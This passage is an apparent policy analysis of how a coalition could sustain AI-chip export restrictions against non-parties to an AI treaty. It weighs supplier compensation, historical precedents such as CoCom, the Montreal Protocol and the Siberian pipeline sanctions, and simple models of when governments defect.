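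The foreign direct product rule can stop backfilling without anyone's agreement, which is its main advantage. It costs the American government little, but foreign companies bear the losses. In the long run it also gives them a reason to replace American parts, and each part they replace weakens the rule.

Direct compensation would give a supplier less reason to lobby, but the supplier's loss is hard to establish. Estimates of Nvidia's forgone revenue range from $10.5 billion to about $74 billion, depending mostly on assumptions about what Beijing would have allowed. A government should pay for lost profit instead of lost revenue. If it paid ASML €1 billion for €1 billion of machines the company never built, ASML would be better off than if it had built and sold them. Paying only for audited write-downs would avoid much of the guesswork, but then a company could safely build up stock for a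 market it expected to lose.

Under a purchase guarantee, governments would buy what the supplier could not sell elsewhere. The guarantee would cost governments nothing in a shortage, because other customers would buy the products. It would cost them the most in a slump, when suppliers would otherwise press hardest for looser rules. A guarantee works for machines that other chipmakers can use, but it would have worked badly for Nvidia's H20 chip, which few customers outside China wanted. It also cannot replace the revenue suppliers earn from servicing machines.

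Members could also favour one another's suppliers, for example by giving ASML's machines preference in subsidised chip plants. Amuse on X suggests something similar, listing planned American plants among the interests to bring into negotiations with the Dutch. But ASML already has more orders than it can fill in 2027 and 2028, so promising it more would help it little for now. The Senate text mentions "positive incentives" for allies, but neither text provides any money.

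### A common fund

Suppose three allied countries, A, B and C, lose 10, 4 and 1 units of profit by refusing sales, 15 in total. They set up a fund that repays every loss in full, and each country contributes in proportion to its GDP. A has 80% of their combined GDP, and B and C have 10% each.

| Member | Loss from refusing | Contribution | Payment from the fund | Final cost | Change due to the fund |
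| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | Pays 2 more |
| B | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | Pays 2.5 less |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Pays 0.5 more |

The fund moves some of B's loss to A and C without reducing the total cost, which could be worthwhile for them if B would otherwise keep selling. B resembles the Netherlands, a small economy with a large supplier. C has the weakest reason to join, because it would get the same security without paying if the other two went ahead.

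The formula also rewards members for overstating their losses. If B reports a loss of 8 instead of 4, the fund has to raise 19 units. B pays in 1.9 and receives 8, so after its real loss of 4 it is 2.1 units ahead. The other members pay 90% of whatever B adds to its claim. A would gain much less by exaggerating, since it pays 80% of whatever it adds. The members could cap each payment or repay only half of a loss, but they would still need auditors with access to one another's companies.

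Repaying governments would not be enough either. If the Dutch government received 4 units and kept them, ASML would lobby as hard as before.

### Does the leading country have to pay first?

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that a country wins more support for economic sanctions if it visibly bears costs itself. She combined statistics on about a hundred cases since 1945 with detailed histories, and found more cooperation where the leading country accepted higher costs. A government that has already hurt its own companies is less likely to abandon the policy and leave its allies exposed than one that has only made promises. She also found that international institutions helped, partly because they made it harder for governments to break their promises.

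Her statistics do not establish what caused the cooperation. A government may accept high costs mainly when the threat is serious, and its allies may join for the same reason. Still, the events of 2022 and 2023 fit her argument. Washington restricted Lam, Applied Materials and KLA first, and the Dutch and Japanese followed within a year, though American pressure also played a part.

The approval of H200 sales worked in the opposite direction, because Washington was asking ASML to give up more of its Chinese business while letting Nvidia regain some of its own and taking a share of the proceeds. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said of this, "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense", according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The Dutch trade minister made the same complaint, according to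 *ASML Aktie* (2026), published a day before the report on the servicing compromise.

The US government can partly answer the charge of inconsistency, because it can sell chips and still have reason to withhold the machines that make them, and American toolmakers are still subject to the servicing ban. The Dutch would probably have objected to the MATCH Act even if Trump had never approved H200 sales, because their sovereignty argument does not depend on that approval. But the approval gave them good reason to doubt that the United States would share the sacrifice, or that its policy would stay the same once they had complied.

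The defence bill could repair some of this damage by restricting sales to China of both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and ASML's machines. But in a shortage Nvidia can sell those chips to other buyers, so allies may not see the ban as much of a sacrifice.

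## Did earlier export bans survive their suppliers' losses?

Governments have often told companies to give up foreign sales, so the Dutch quarrel with Washington over ASML has several precedents. Five earlier restrictions are similar enough to chip controls to be useful comparisons: the ozone treaty's rules on trade with non-parties, the Cold War embargo on communist countries, the American sanctions of 1982 on a Soviet gas pipeline, and American controls on powerful computers and on commercial satellites. These cases were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show how often export bans fail.

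### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The protocol is the closest precedent for a chip coalition because Article 4 restricted trade with countries that had not joined. The economist Scott Barrett drew on it for his theory of when such restrictions are credible.

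In its original wording, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. It also barred developing countries that had joined from exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993. Richer members could still export them, but from 1993 those exports counted toward the exporter's own consumption limit. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, according to the treaty text in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989).

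Suppose a country is allowed to consume 100 tonnes a year, makes 120 and exports 20 to a non-party. The earlier method subtracts those exports, so the country's consumption is 100 tonnes, which is within its limit. The later method doesn't subtract them, so its consumption is 120 tonnes, and it can keep exporting 20 only if it supplies its own customers with 20 tonnes less. In 1990 the members agreed to add an outright ban on these exports.

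The ban applied to few countries because most had joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, before the export restrictions began, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The treaty also suited the main suppliers. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, with about a quarter of the world market, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It could sell replacement chemicals, which cost more, and limits on cheap CFCs created customers for them. Richer countries gave poorer ones a reason to join by paying into a fund that covered the cost of switching. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

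The trade restrictions, the replacements and the money all encouraged the same outcome, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed. The restrictions are still in force, but this is weak evidence that suppliers will tolerate losing customers, because these suppliers lost few.

A chip coalition could copy the treaty's provision that let members exempt a non-party that kept to the limits anyway. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* is one of a group of decisions about such countries, including one on Colombia. A government that did not want to sign an AI agreement might still accept inspections in return for chips.

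The import bans would be harder to copy. They hurt non-parties that wanted to sell to members, but most countries have no AI chips to sell. A chip coalition would have to rely mainly on refusing to supply non-members.

### CoCom

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares CoCom with today's chip controls. Much of its evidence comes from *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's earlier history of the committee.

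CoCom lasted 45 years, under more favorable conditions than a chip coalition would have. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' total trade, and most members belonged to a military alliance against the Soviet Union. Some neutral countries could have supplied the same goods, so the United States made side agreements with Sweden and Switzerland.

During the Korean War, the members of CoCom adopted a stricter list for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade for its exporters and for Hong Kong, and the stricter list made little sense when China could get many of the same goods through the Soviet Union. In 1957, after the list had been in place for about five years, Britain abandoned it despite American objections, and most other members soon followed.

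The United States kept its own, almost total embargo on China until 1971, so American companies lost sales that European and Japanese competitors could now make. The historian Kailai Huang, in *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*, finds that many American business people asked for a review of the embargo after 1957. They could not overcome opposition from officials and the "China lobby", which campaigned against the communist government. The Chinese market was also too small to make them try very hard. The embargo lasted more than a decade after these requests, but the companies had much less at stake than Nvidia does.

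CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc weakened more gradually. Members could request an exception to sell a controlled item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. By the 1970s there were thousands of exceptions a year. As the United States requested more for its own companies, other members did too. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. BIS similarly loosened its controls when it licensed the H20.

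Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, broke the export rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The violations came to light in the 1980s. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well.

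The Toshiba affair led to stricter enforcement, not looser rules. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred its parent company from US government contracts. The American market was worth far more to Toshiba than the sale of a few milling machines, so the company probably wouldn't have made the sale if it had expected this penalty.

The embargo's effectiveness is less certain. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that the Soviet Union had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s by acquiring Western technology. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from people with an interest in the controls. Lind and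 Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to use foreign technology held it back more than CoCom did.

Commercial losses did not end CoCom. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) attributes CoCom's end in 1994 partly to disagreement over which countries to control after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member make its own export decisions and does not prevent backfilling, in which one member sells what another has refused to sell.

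### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. At the time, Western European companies were making equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their own countries.

The ban stopped General Electric from carrying out a $175 million contract to supply turbine parts to three of these companies, according to Multinational Monitor (1982). Caterpillar's pipelaying machines had an obvious foreign substitute. Its spokesman said that a customer who could not buy from Caterpillar would "simply buy from Komatsu", a Japanese rival that was already discussing with the Soviet Union a contract for 150 machines.

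In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the legal basis was that contracts for American technology had, since the early 1950s, required foreign buyers to follow American rules when exporting the technology or its products. The American government could therefore claim control over turbines from AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, much as it now claims control over foreign chips through the foreign direct product rule.

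The Europeans had more to lose than General Electric. Another Congressional Research Service report (1982) gave the argument that orders for Soviet pipelines, perhaps $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, could make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union, a complaint very similar to the Dutch one about H200 sales.

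European governments told their companies to honour their contracts. John Brown's equipment was soon on its way to a Soviet ship in Scotland, and Washington was expected to respond with only limited sanctions, according to a September 1982 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Later that month, the House of Representatives prepared to vote on overturning Reagan's policy, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote*.

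Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982, according to the notes published with his *Diary Entry* (1982). The original ban had lasted less than 11 months and the extension less than five. Four days before he lifted it, the National Security Council (1982) had met to discuss an agreement with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, which let Reagan retreat without simply admitting defeat.

American suppliers had complained about their losses from the start, but the allies' defiance better explains the retreat. A ban on turbines could hardly work while the manufacturers were shipping them with their governments' support. ASML would find such defiance harder because it needs a continuing supply of American parts.

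### High-performance computers

The computer controls of the 1990s are the closest precedent for today's chip rules, because they also required a licence for products above a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups by risk and put China and Russia in the third. Civilian buyers in that group could buy faster computers without a licence than military buyers could.

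| Date of the change | Threshold for civilian buyers in China and Russia |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

These figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the dates from 1999 are announcement dates. The first two thresholds applied more generally, before the administration created the four groups.

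The threshold rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Some increase was unavoidable, because by 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the 1996 threshold would have required licences to export many home computers. But if single chips doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months, a common rule of thumb, that would justify only an 8- to 16-fold rise over those six years. The most powerful computers improved faster than single chips because their builders also linked more processors together.

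Computer companies argued that foreign competitors would supply whatever they could not. US law had a test for this claim, called foreign availability. GAO explained that the test was met only if buyers could get comparable goods from outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to make the controls ineffective.

In the mid-1990s, it was not clear that foreign suppliers were taking high-performance computer sales from American companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) identified three Japanese competitors, one German and one British, all from countries with export controls similar to America's. Only the German company was known to have sold high-performance computers to the group of countries that included China and Russia. American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales in those countries to foreign competitors.

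The industry also argued, as Nvidia does now, that export revenue paid for the research that kept America ahead. China was too small a customer for this to matter much. In 2004 it bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of US exports of these goods.

GAO also criticized the analysis behind the 1996 decision. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this, and that nobody had assessed how much the computers might help countries such as China militarily. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the threshold for military buyers.

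After the change, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, and computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. By then Congress had already tightened the rules with a law for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS and gave officials ten days to object.

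By 2000 the controls had a more serious problem. Instead of a restricted American computer, a buyer could use a cluster of many unrestricted ones, some of them probably American too, that together ran faster than the limit allowed. In December 2000 GAO called the controls "ineffective" for this reason.

Commercial considerations still seem to have influenced the last increase in the table. A popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would run at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that the chip's launch prompted the change. The Bush administration argued that other countries would sell such computers if the United States did not. GAO concluded the increase was "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

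The industry never got rid of the controls on high-performance computers altogether. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements, and the controls were still in force when GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reviewed a new threshold measured in a different unit.

### Commercial satellites

In the late 1990s Congress investigated whether two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China when Chinese rockets launched their satellites. From 1999 the United States regulated commercial satellite exports as arms exports, even those to allies.

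European manufacturers could also build satellites, and they had a new reason to avoid American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, sold satellites that it advertised as free of American export controls, which meant Chinese rockets could launch them. American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno, who cite these figures from a US Air Force assessment, blame export restrictions that encouraged foreign companies to avoid American technology.

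The satellite controls probably caused some of the loss in market share, but the figures do not show how much. Demand for communications satellites slumped after the technology bubble burst in 2000. Customers order few commercial satellites each year, so a handful of contracts can change a company's market share. European manufacturers might also have gained share without the controls. The evidence of commercial harm is weaker still for encryption software, which Washington freed from export controls in stages up to 2000. Those lost sales are especially hard to count because free software was available from other countries.

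The satellite controls lasted 15 years. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the less restrictive Commerce Department list, which gave suppliers relief in the markets where they were losing sales to European competitors. It kept the ban on exporting satellites to China, the original target of the controls.

The satellite controls may have lasted so long partly because Congress had written them into law, so the president needed a new law to relax them. Presidents could raise the computer thresholds themselves after notifying Congress, and they announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002. A coalition that wants its restrictions to last should therefore prefer laws to regulations, although a law is harder to correct if it harms the wrong companies.

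### Lost sales or spreading technology?

A company loses the same revenue from an export ban whether its customer goes without or buys from someone else, but the government's gain depends on which happens. If the customer goes without, the ban is working and the lost sale is unavoidable, so relaxing the ban is a concession to suppliers. If the customer finds a good substitute, the company loses money and the government gains little, so relaxing the ban may be sensible.

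Britain made its 1957 decision partly because it wanted the trade, but banned goods were also getting through by way of the Soviet Union. The pipeline sanctions failed mainly because European suppliers refused to accept their losses. The Soviet Union could buy from Komatsu instead of Caterpillar, but it still needed turbines from the companies that Washington was trying to stop.

The case for relaxing the computer controls grew stronger between 1996 and 2000. In 1996 officials said that the technology had spread, but GAO found little evidence of unrestricted foreign supply, and American companies had lost no sales to foreign rivals. Relaxing the controls then looks more like a concession to exporters, or at best a bet that the officials' claim would soon be true. By 2000 computer clusters had made that claim much more convincing. In the satellite industry, European companies could replace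 American suppliers, and the controls had probably helped them develop that ability.

Washington's approval of the H200 is closer to the computer decision of 1996, because Chinese chipmakers still could not meet demand in late 2026.

### How AI chips compare

| Restricted goods | Concentration of supply | Pace of obsolescence | Substitutes for a refused buyer | What suppliers gained from the regime |
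| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate, with DuPont making about a quarter | Slow | Replacement chemicals, often from the same companies | A market for more expensive replacements |
| CoCom goods | High, with a few neutral suppliers | Slow for machine tools, fast for electronics | Theft, smuggling and members that broke the rules | Some protection against competitors in other member countries |
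| Pipeline equipment | Low for pipelaying machines, higher for turbines | Slow | Komatsu's machines and European turbines | Nothing |
| High-performance computers | High, mostly American and Japanese | Very fast | Few foreign computers, but later clusters of ordinary ones | Nothing |
| Commercial satellites | Moderate, mostly American and European | Slow | European satellites without American parts | Nothing for American companies, new customers for European ones |
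| AI chips | Very high | Fast | Chinese chips in short supply, smuggled chips and rented computing power | Nothing, though a shortage makes refusal cheaper |

Concentrated supply is the main advantage of a chip coalition. The Soviet Union could buy pipelaying machines from Japan, but no company outside the five main supplier countries can replace TSMC or ASML at present. Because chips become obsolete quickly, a country refused new ones soon falls behind, but a fixed performance threshold also soon covers ordinary products. The coalition would have to keep raising the threshold, and each increase would give suppliers another chance to ask for a larger one than technical progress required.

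The ozone treaty also benefited because DuPont could sell a replacement to customers who gave up CFCs. Nvidia has nothing comparable to sell to a country that cannot buy its chips. Compensation or guaranteed purchases by members could only partly make up for the lost sales.

China's size also makes the comparison with CoCom less encouraging. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while the Soviet Union was an insignificant trading partner for CoCom's members. A coalition that included China and refused chips only to smaller countries would be more like CoCom.

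## Could a coalition keep refusing chips to countries outside an AI agreement?

A government that joins a chip coalition can change its mind later. It will keep refusing sales to non-parties only while refusing looks better to it than selling, which is the case as long as

B + C + P ≥ w × L

B is the security benefit the member gets from its own refusal, compared with selling. C is the compensation it receives for refusing, and P is the penalty for selling, such as sanctions. L is the profit its suppliers give up by refusing, which is close to zero when other customers are waiting for the same product. The weight w is how much the government values a dollar of that profit relative to a dollar of public benefit, and it may be greater than 1.

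### The weight of a supplier's loss

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman explained where *w* comes from in *Protection for Sale* (1994). In their model, organised industries offer a government political contributions that depend on the policy it chooses, and the government cares about both the contributions and the public's welfare. An industry offers more for a policy that is worth more to it, so the government acts as if the industry's dollars counted for more than other people's. If the government values a dollar of public welfare *a* times as much as a dollar of contributions, then *w* is (1 + *a*)/*a*. For example, *w* is 1.5 if *a* is 2.

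Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers in 1983. They found that the government valued public welfare dozens of times more than contributions, so w was only about 1.02. That figure is probably too low for chips, because a president who worries about the stock market will give Nvidia's profits extra weight however much the company contributes. But some supporters of controls are organised too, so the government may also give extra weight to B.

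### Three cases

The table shows one member with one large supplier. The figures are invented, in billions of dollars a year, and w is 1.5.

| Case | B | C | P | L | B + C + P | 1.5 × L | What the member does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full order books | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Slump | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 | Sells |
| Slump, with another member already selling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | Sells |

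Refusing a sale is easy when the supplier's order books are full, because it can sell nearly all of those chips to someone else. In the slump, refusing has the same security benefit, but the supplier has idle factories and the government is $4 billion better off if it allows the sale.

The second defection is easier than the first. If another member is already selling, the non-party can get most of what it wants, and B drops to $1 billion. The threat of a penalty is also weaker because one country has just sold chips without being penalized. The supplier has less to gain, since it would share the market with its rival, but the gap still widens from $4 billion to $5.5 billion.

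Compensation could close the gap in the ordinary slump, but the amount needed depends on who pays. If other members pay the supplier, each dollar cancels $1.50 of weighted loss, so about $2.7 billion is enough. If the member's own taxpayers pay, each dollar also costs the public a dollar, so the net gain is only 50 cents and closing the gap takes the full $8 billion.

The penalty also has to be credible. If the Netherlands began selling restricted machines to a non-party, the other members could threaten to stop buying from ASML, but their own chipmakers would have nowhere else to buy EUV machines.

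### Barrett on trade restrictions

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions. In Barrett's theory, a threat to stop trading with free riders works only if members would gain by carrying it out, which depends on how many countries have joined.

Suppose 20 countries each earn $1 billion a year from trade with each of the others. Joining a treaty costs a country $5 billion a year, and members do not trade with non-members. When five countries have joined, a sixth would lose $5 billion a year by staying out but $19 billion by joining, because it would pay the $5 billion and give up its trade with the 14 countries still outside. Joining becomes cheaper than staying out once there are more than 12 members. When 13 have joined, for example, the next country would lose $11 billion by joining and $13 billion by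 staying out, so it joins, and the others follow.

The members' threat becomes more believable as more countries join, because each member gives up less trade to carry it out. With five members, each would give up $15 billion of trade, but with 19, each would give up only $1 billion. A treaty can avoid the difficult early stage by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

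For a coalition restricting chip sales, which countries join matters more than how many. Most countries have no AI chips to sell, so they give up no chip sales by joining. Each country that joins becomes a permitted buyer, so suppliers lose fewer sales by refusing the rest. That makes the refusal more credible and gives the remaining countries more reason to join.

China is the largest customer a coalition might have to refuse, so a coalition without China would have to give up its most valuable sales from the start. A coalition that included China would find it much easier to keep refusing chips to outsiders, but it is also less close to being formed.

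It also matters whether countries decide together. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) starts from the observation that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation on problems like climate change, and examines whether linking the two would help. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) concludes that if countries decide on the link separately, the decision is at best a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what it expects the others to do, and they may well settle on the worse outcome.

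Chips are a harder case than the one they start from, because backfilling makes the refusal itself vulnerable to free riding.

### Why a sensible threat may not last

A government can also abandon a policy that was right when announced. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government wants nobody to build. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there, but people build anyway because they know it will prefer to protect the houses once enough are standing. The policy is time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out.

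Suppose a coalition refuses to sell chips to a country in order to make it sign an agreement, and after four years the country still has not signed. If the members now think it never will, they have a good reason to stop refusing, because another year of lost sales will not change the country's decision. The country can foresee this and wait for sales to resume instead of signing.

A refusal meant to slow a country's AI development is less vulnerable to commercial pressure than one meant to make the country sign the agreement, because each further year of refusal does some good even if the country never signs. Members who want both outcomes should therefore be careful about justifying the refusal mainly as a way to win signatures. If the signatures did not come, the policy would look like a failure even while it was slowing AI development.

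### How the terms change over the years

The next table follows one member for 12 years, with w set at 1.5, a penalty of $2 billion and no compensation. The figures are again invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

| Year | What has happened | B | L | B + P | 1.5 × L | What the member does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Shortage | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| 3 | Slump | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 | Sells |
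| 5 | Shortage again, but more diversion | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| 8 | Slump, and the non-party makes half its own chips | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Sells |
| 12 | The non-party makes nearly all its own chips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | Refuses |

Refusing is the better choice by a total of $6.75 billion over the five years shown. But the member still sells in two of those years, and once it has sold, others would have little reason to believe its later refusals. A coalition therefore has to plan for its worst year, and average costs and benefits are a poor guide to whether it will last.

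Diversion mainly reduces the benefit of refusing sales, while substitution reduces both the benefit and the commercial loss. By year 12, the member refuses only to avoid the penalty, and its refusal achieves almost nothing.

Refusing chips to a non-party might do more good in year 3 than in year 1. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote Scher and colleagues' draft, expects a non-party's stock of useful hardware to shrink as its chips wear out. Whether the added benefit lasts depends on how quickly the non-party learns to make its own chips.

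### Two readings of 2025 and 2026

The United States barred H20 exports to China in April 2025, licensed them in August, and by January 2026 was ready to license exports of the much better H200. One reading is that a government will lift export restrictions as soon as someone offers it something it wants, such as magnets or a quarter of the proceeds from chip sales. Trump's remark that China could have Blackwell chips in two or three years fits this reading.

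BIS issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, just as Trump began a trip to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often makes technology threats before such meetings. If the rule was meant as leverage, he might drop it in return for a large enough concession.

On the other reading, Washington can maintain restrictions despite commercial pressure. It never licensed Blackwell or Rubin chips for China, although Nvidia wanted to sell Blackwell there and its chief executive could telephone the president. The November rule then closed a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as the latest in a series of steps to limit China's use of American chips for training.

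Both sets of facts fit the condition above. Nvidia had few other customers for the H20 and more H200s than it could easily sell, so blocking those sales to China was expensive, and Washington eventually allowed them. Washington kept blocking Blackwell sales to China, which cost Nvidia little current revenue because the company could not make enough Blackwell chips for its permitted customers. The November rule also came during a shortage.

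Officials who thought only about security might have made the same decisions, because the H20 and H200 were also less powerful than Blackwell. This pattern therefore does not prove that Nvidia's losses drove the decisions.

The second reading still has a weakness that the first does not. The US government has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China only in years when Nvidia could sell them to other buyers. The restriction survived heavy lobbying, but nobody yet knows what the government would do if Nvidia had a large unsold stock of its newest chips and China wanted to buy them.

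The bargaining theory has had one small test, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. They left their dispute over chip controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). That counts slightly against the theory, although Trump may have been keeping the rule to bargain with at their next meeting in December.

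### Can a bargaining chip predict conduct under a treaty?

A unilateral control is easier to trade away than a treaty obligation would be. When Washington licensed the H20, it broke no promise to another government, so it faced almost no penalty. Under a treaty, a member that sold restricted chips in return for magnets would be breaking its promise to the other members, and they could retaliate.

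China also could get the chips only by bargaining, since there was no agreement it could sign. A treaty would set a fixed condition for access, which is signing it. Members could then cite that condition to refuse a government that offered something else, though they would not be obliged to refuse.

The present arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi, and a treaty should outlast both of them. Ng reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

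Under a treaty, though, American officials would still grant the licences, and Nvidia would still lobby them. The events of 2025 and 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence of how the US government weighs a supplier's losses, but hardly any evidence of how it would respond to a penalty. The missing evidence may matter less than it seems, because the United States would be the hardest member to punish. The other members need its chips and design software, and in most cases its military protection.

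Current controls mainly target China, a rival that both American parties distrust. A treaty would add a difficulty, because the coalition would also have to refuse chips to friendly countries that had not signed. Even a government that gladly denies chips to China might find it awkward to refuse the Emirates.

### Chips for non-parties in the published proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues has detailed rules on who may buy what. A technical body would authorise and track the sales, under an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China.

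| Goods | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

The last row covers far more trade than the rest. "Advanced" here means chips of the 28-nanometre generation, which entered production around 2011, or better. That includes chips for phones and many other ordinary products. The draft sets no presumption of denial for these, so the technical body could approve them routinely. If it did not, TSMC and Samsung could lose much more than they would from the refusal of AI chips alone.

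Even for trade between members, the draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built factories and then left could keep making chips for a long time.

Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used it for banned training. Rentals would reduce chip suppliers' losses, because suppliers could sell to data centres that served non-party customers, but they would also give non-parties less reason to join. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban such rentals if necessary.

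The treaty would hurt chip suppliers mostly by reducing demand from their customers inside the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Some of Nvidia's largest customers would then need far fewer chips, so the treaty could cause a slump by itself.

However, the Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the members make each year. If companies were already selling every chip they were allowed to make, refusing to sell to non-parties would cost them nothing more. They would probably lobby against the production limit or the whole treaty, and care less about the clause on non-parties.

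The draft's rules on chip sales offer suppliers no compensation and give most supplier countries no vote. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be refusing sales under rules that the United States and China could change without them. After the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act, it is hard to imagine the Netherlands accepting this. However, Scher and colleagues expect that countries with particular leverage over AI development might join the Council, and ASML would give the Dutch a strong claim to a seat.

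Other proposals are less detailed. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would restrict only large quantities of chips, which reduces exporters' losses but gives buyers a reason to split large orders into small ones. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that signatories restrict non-signatories' access to high-end hardware through export controls and offer technical support to countries that join.

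The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds other incentives to join, including access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work and bans on importing AI services from countries outside the agreement. It expects some companies to lobby against joining because less careful competitors abroad could undercut them. It does not discuss lobbying by chip suppliers inside the coalition, who would gain most directly from an exception.

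### Laws that are slow to change

Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could set economic policy by laws that take effect only after two years, so that a government could not change its policy to suit the moment. A coalition could require each member to put its refusals into law, with a similar delay before any relaxation. A supplier in a slump would then know that even a successful campaign to relax the restrictions would bring no sales for two years, by which time the slump might be over.

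American export controls on satellites, while set by statute, lasted longer than controls on computers, which presidents could adjust. But an administration that dislikes a law can weaken it by granting licences generously or investigating few violations. A law also binds only the country that passes it.

The two-year delay should apply only to loosening the restrictions. If tightening them also took two years, the coalition could not respond to a new kind of chip until the chip was nearly obsolete.

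### Waivers that need everyone's consent

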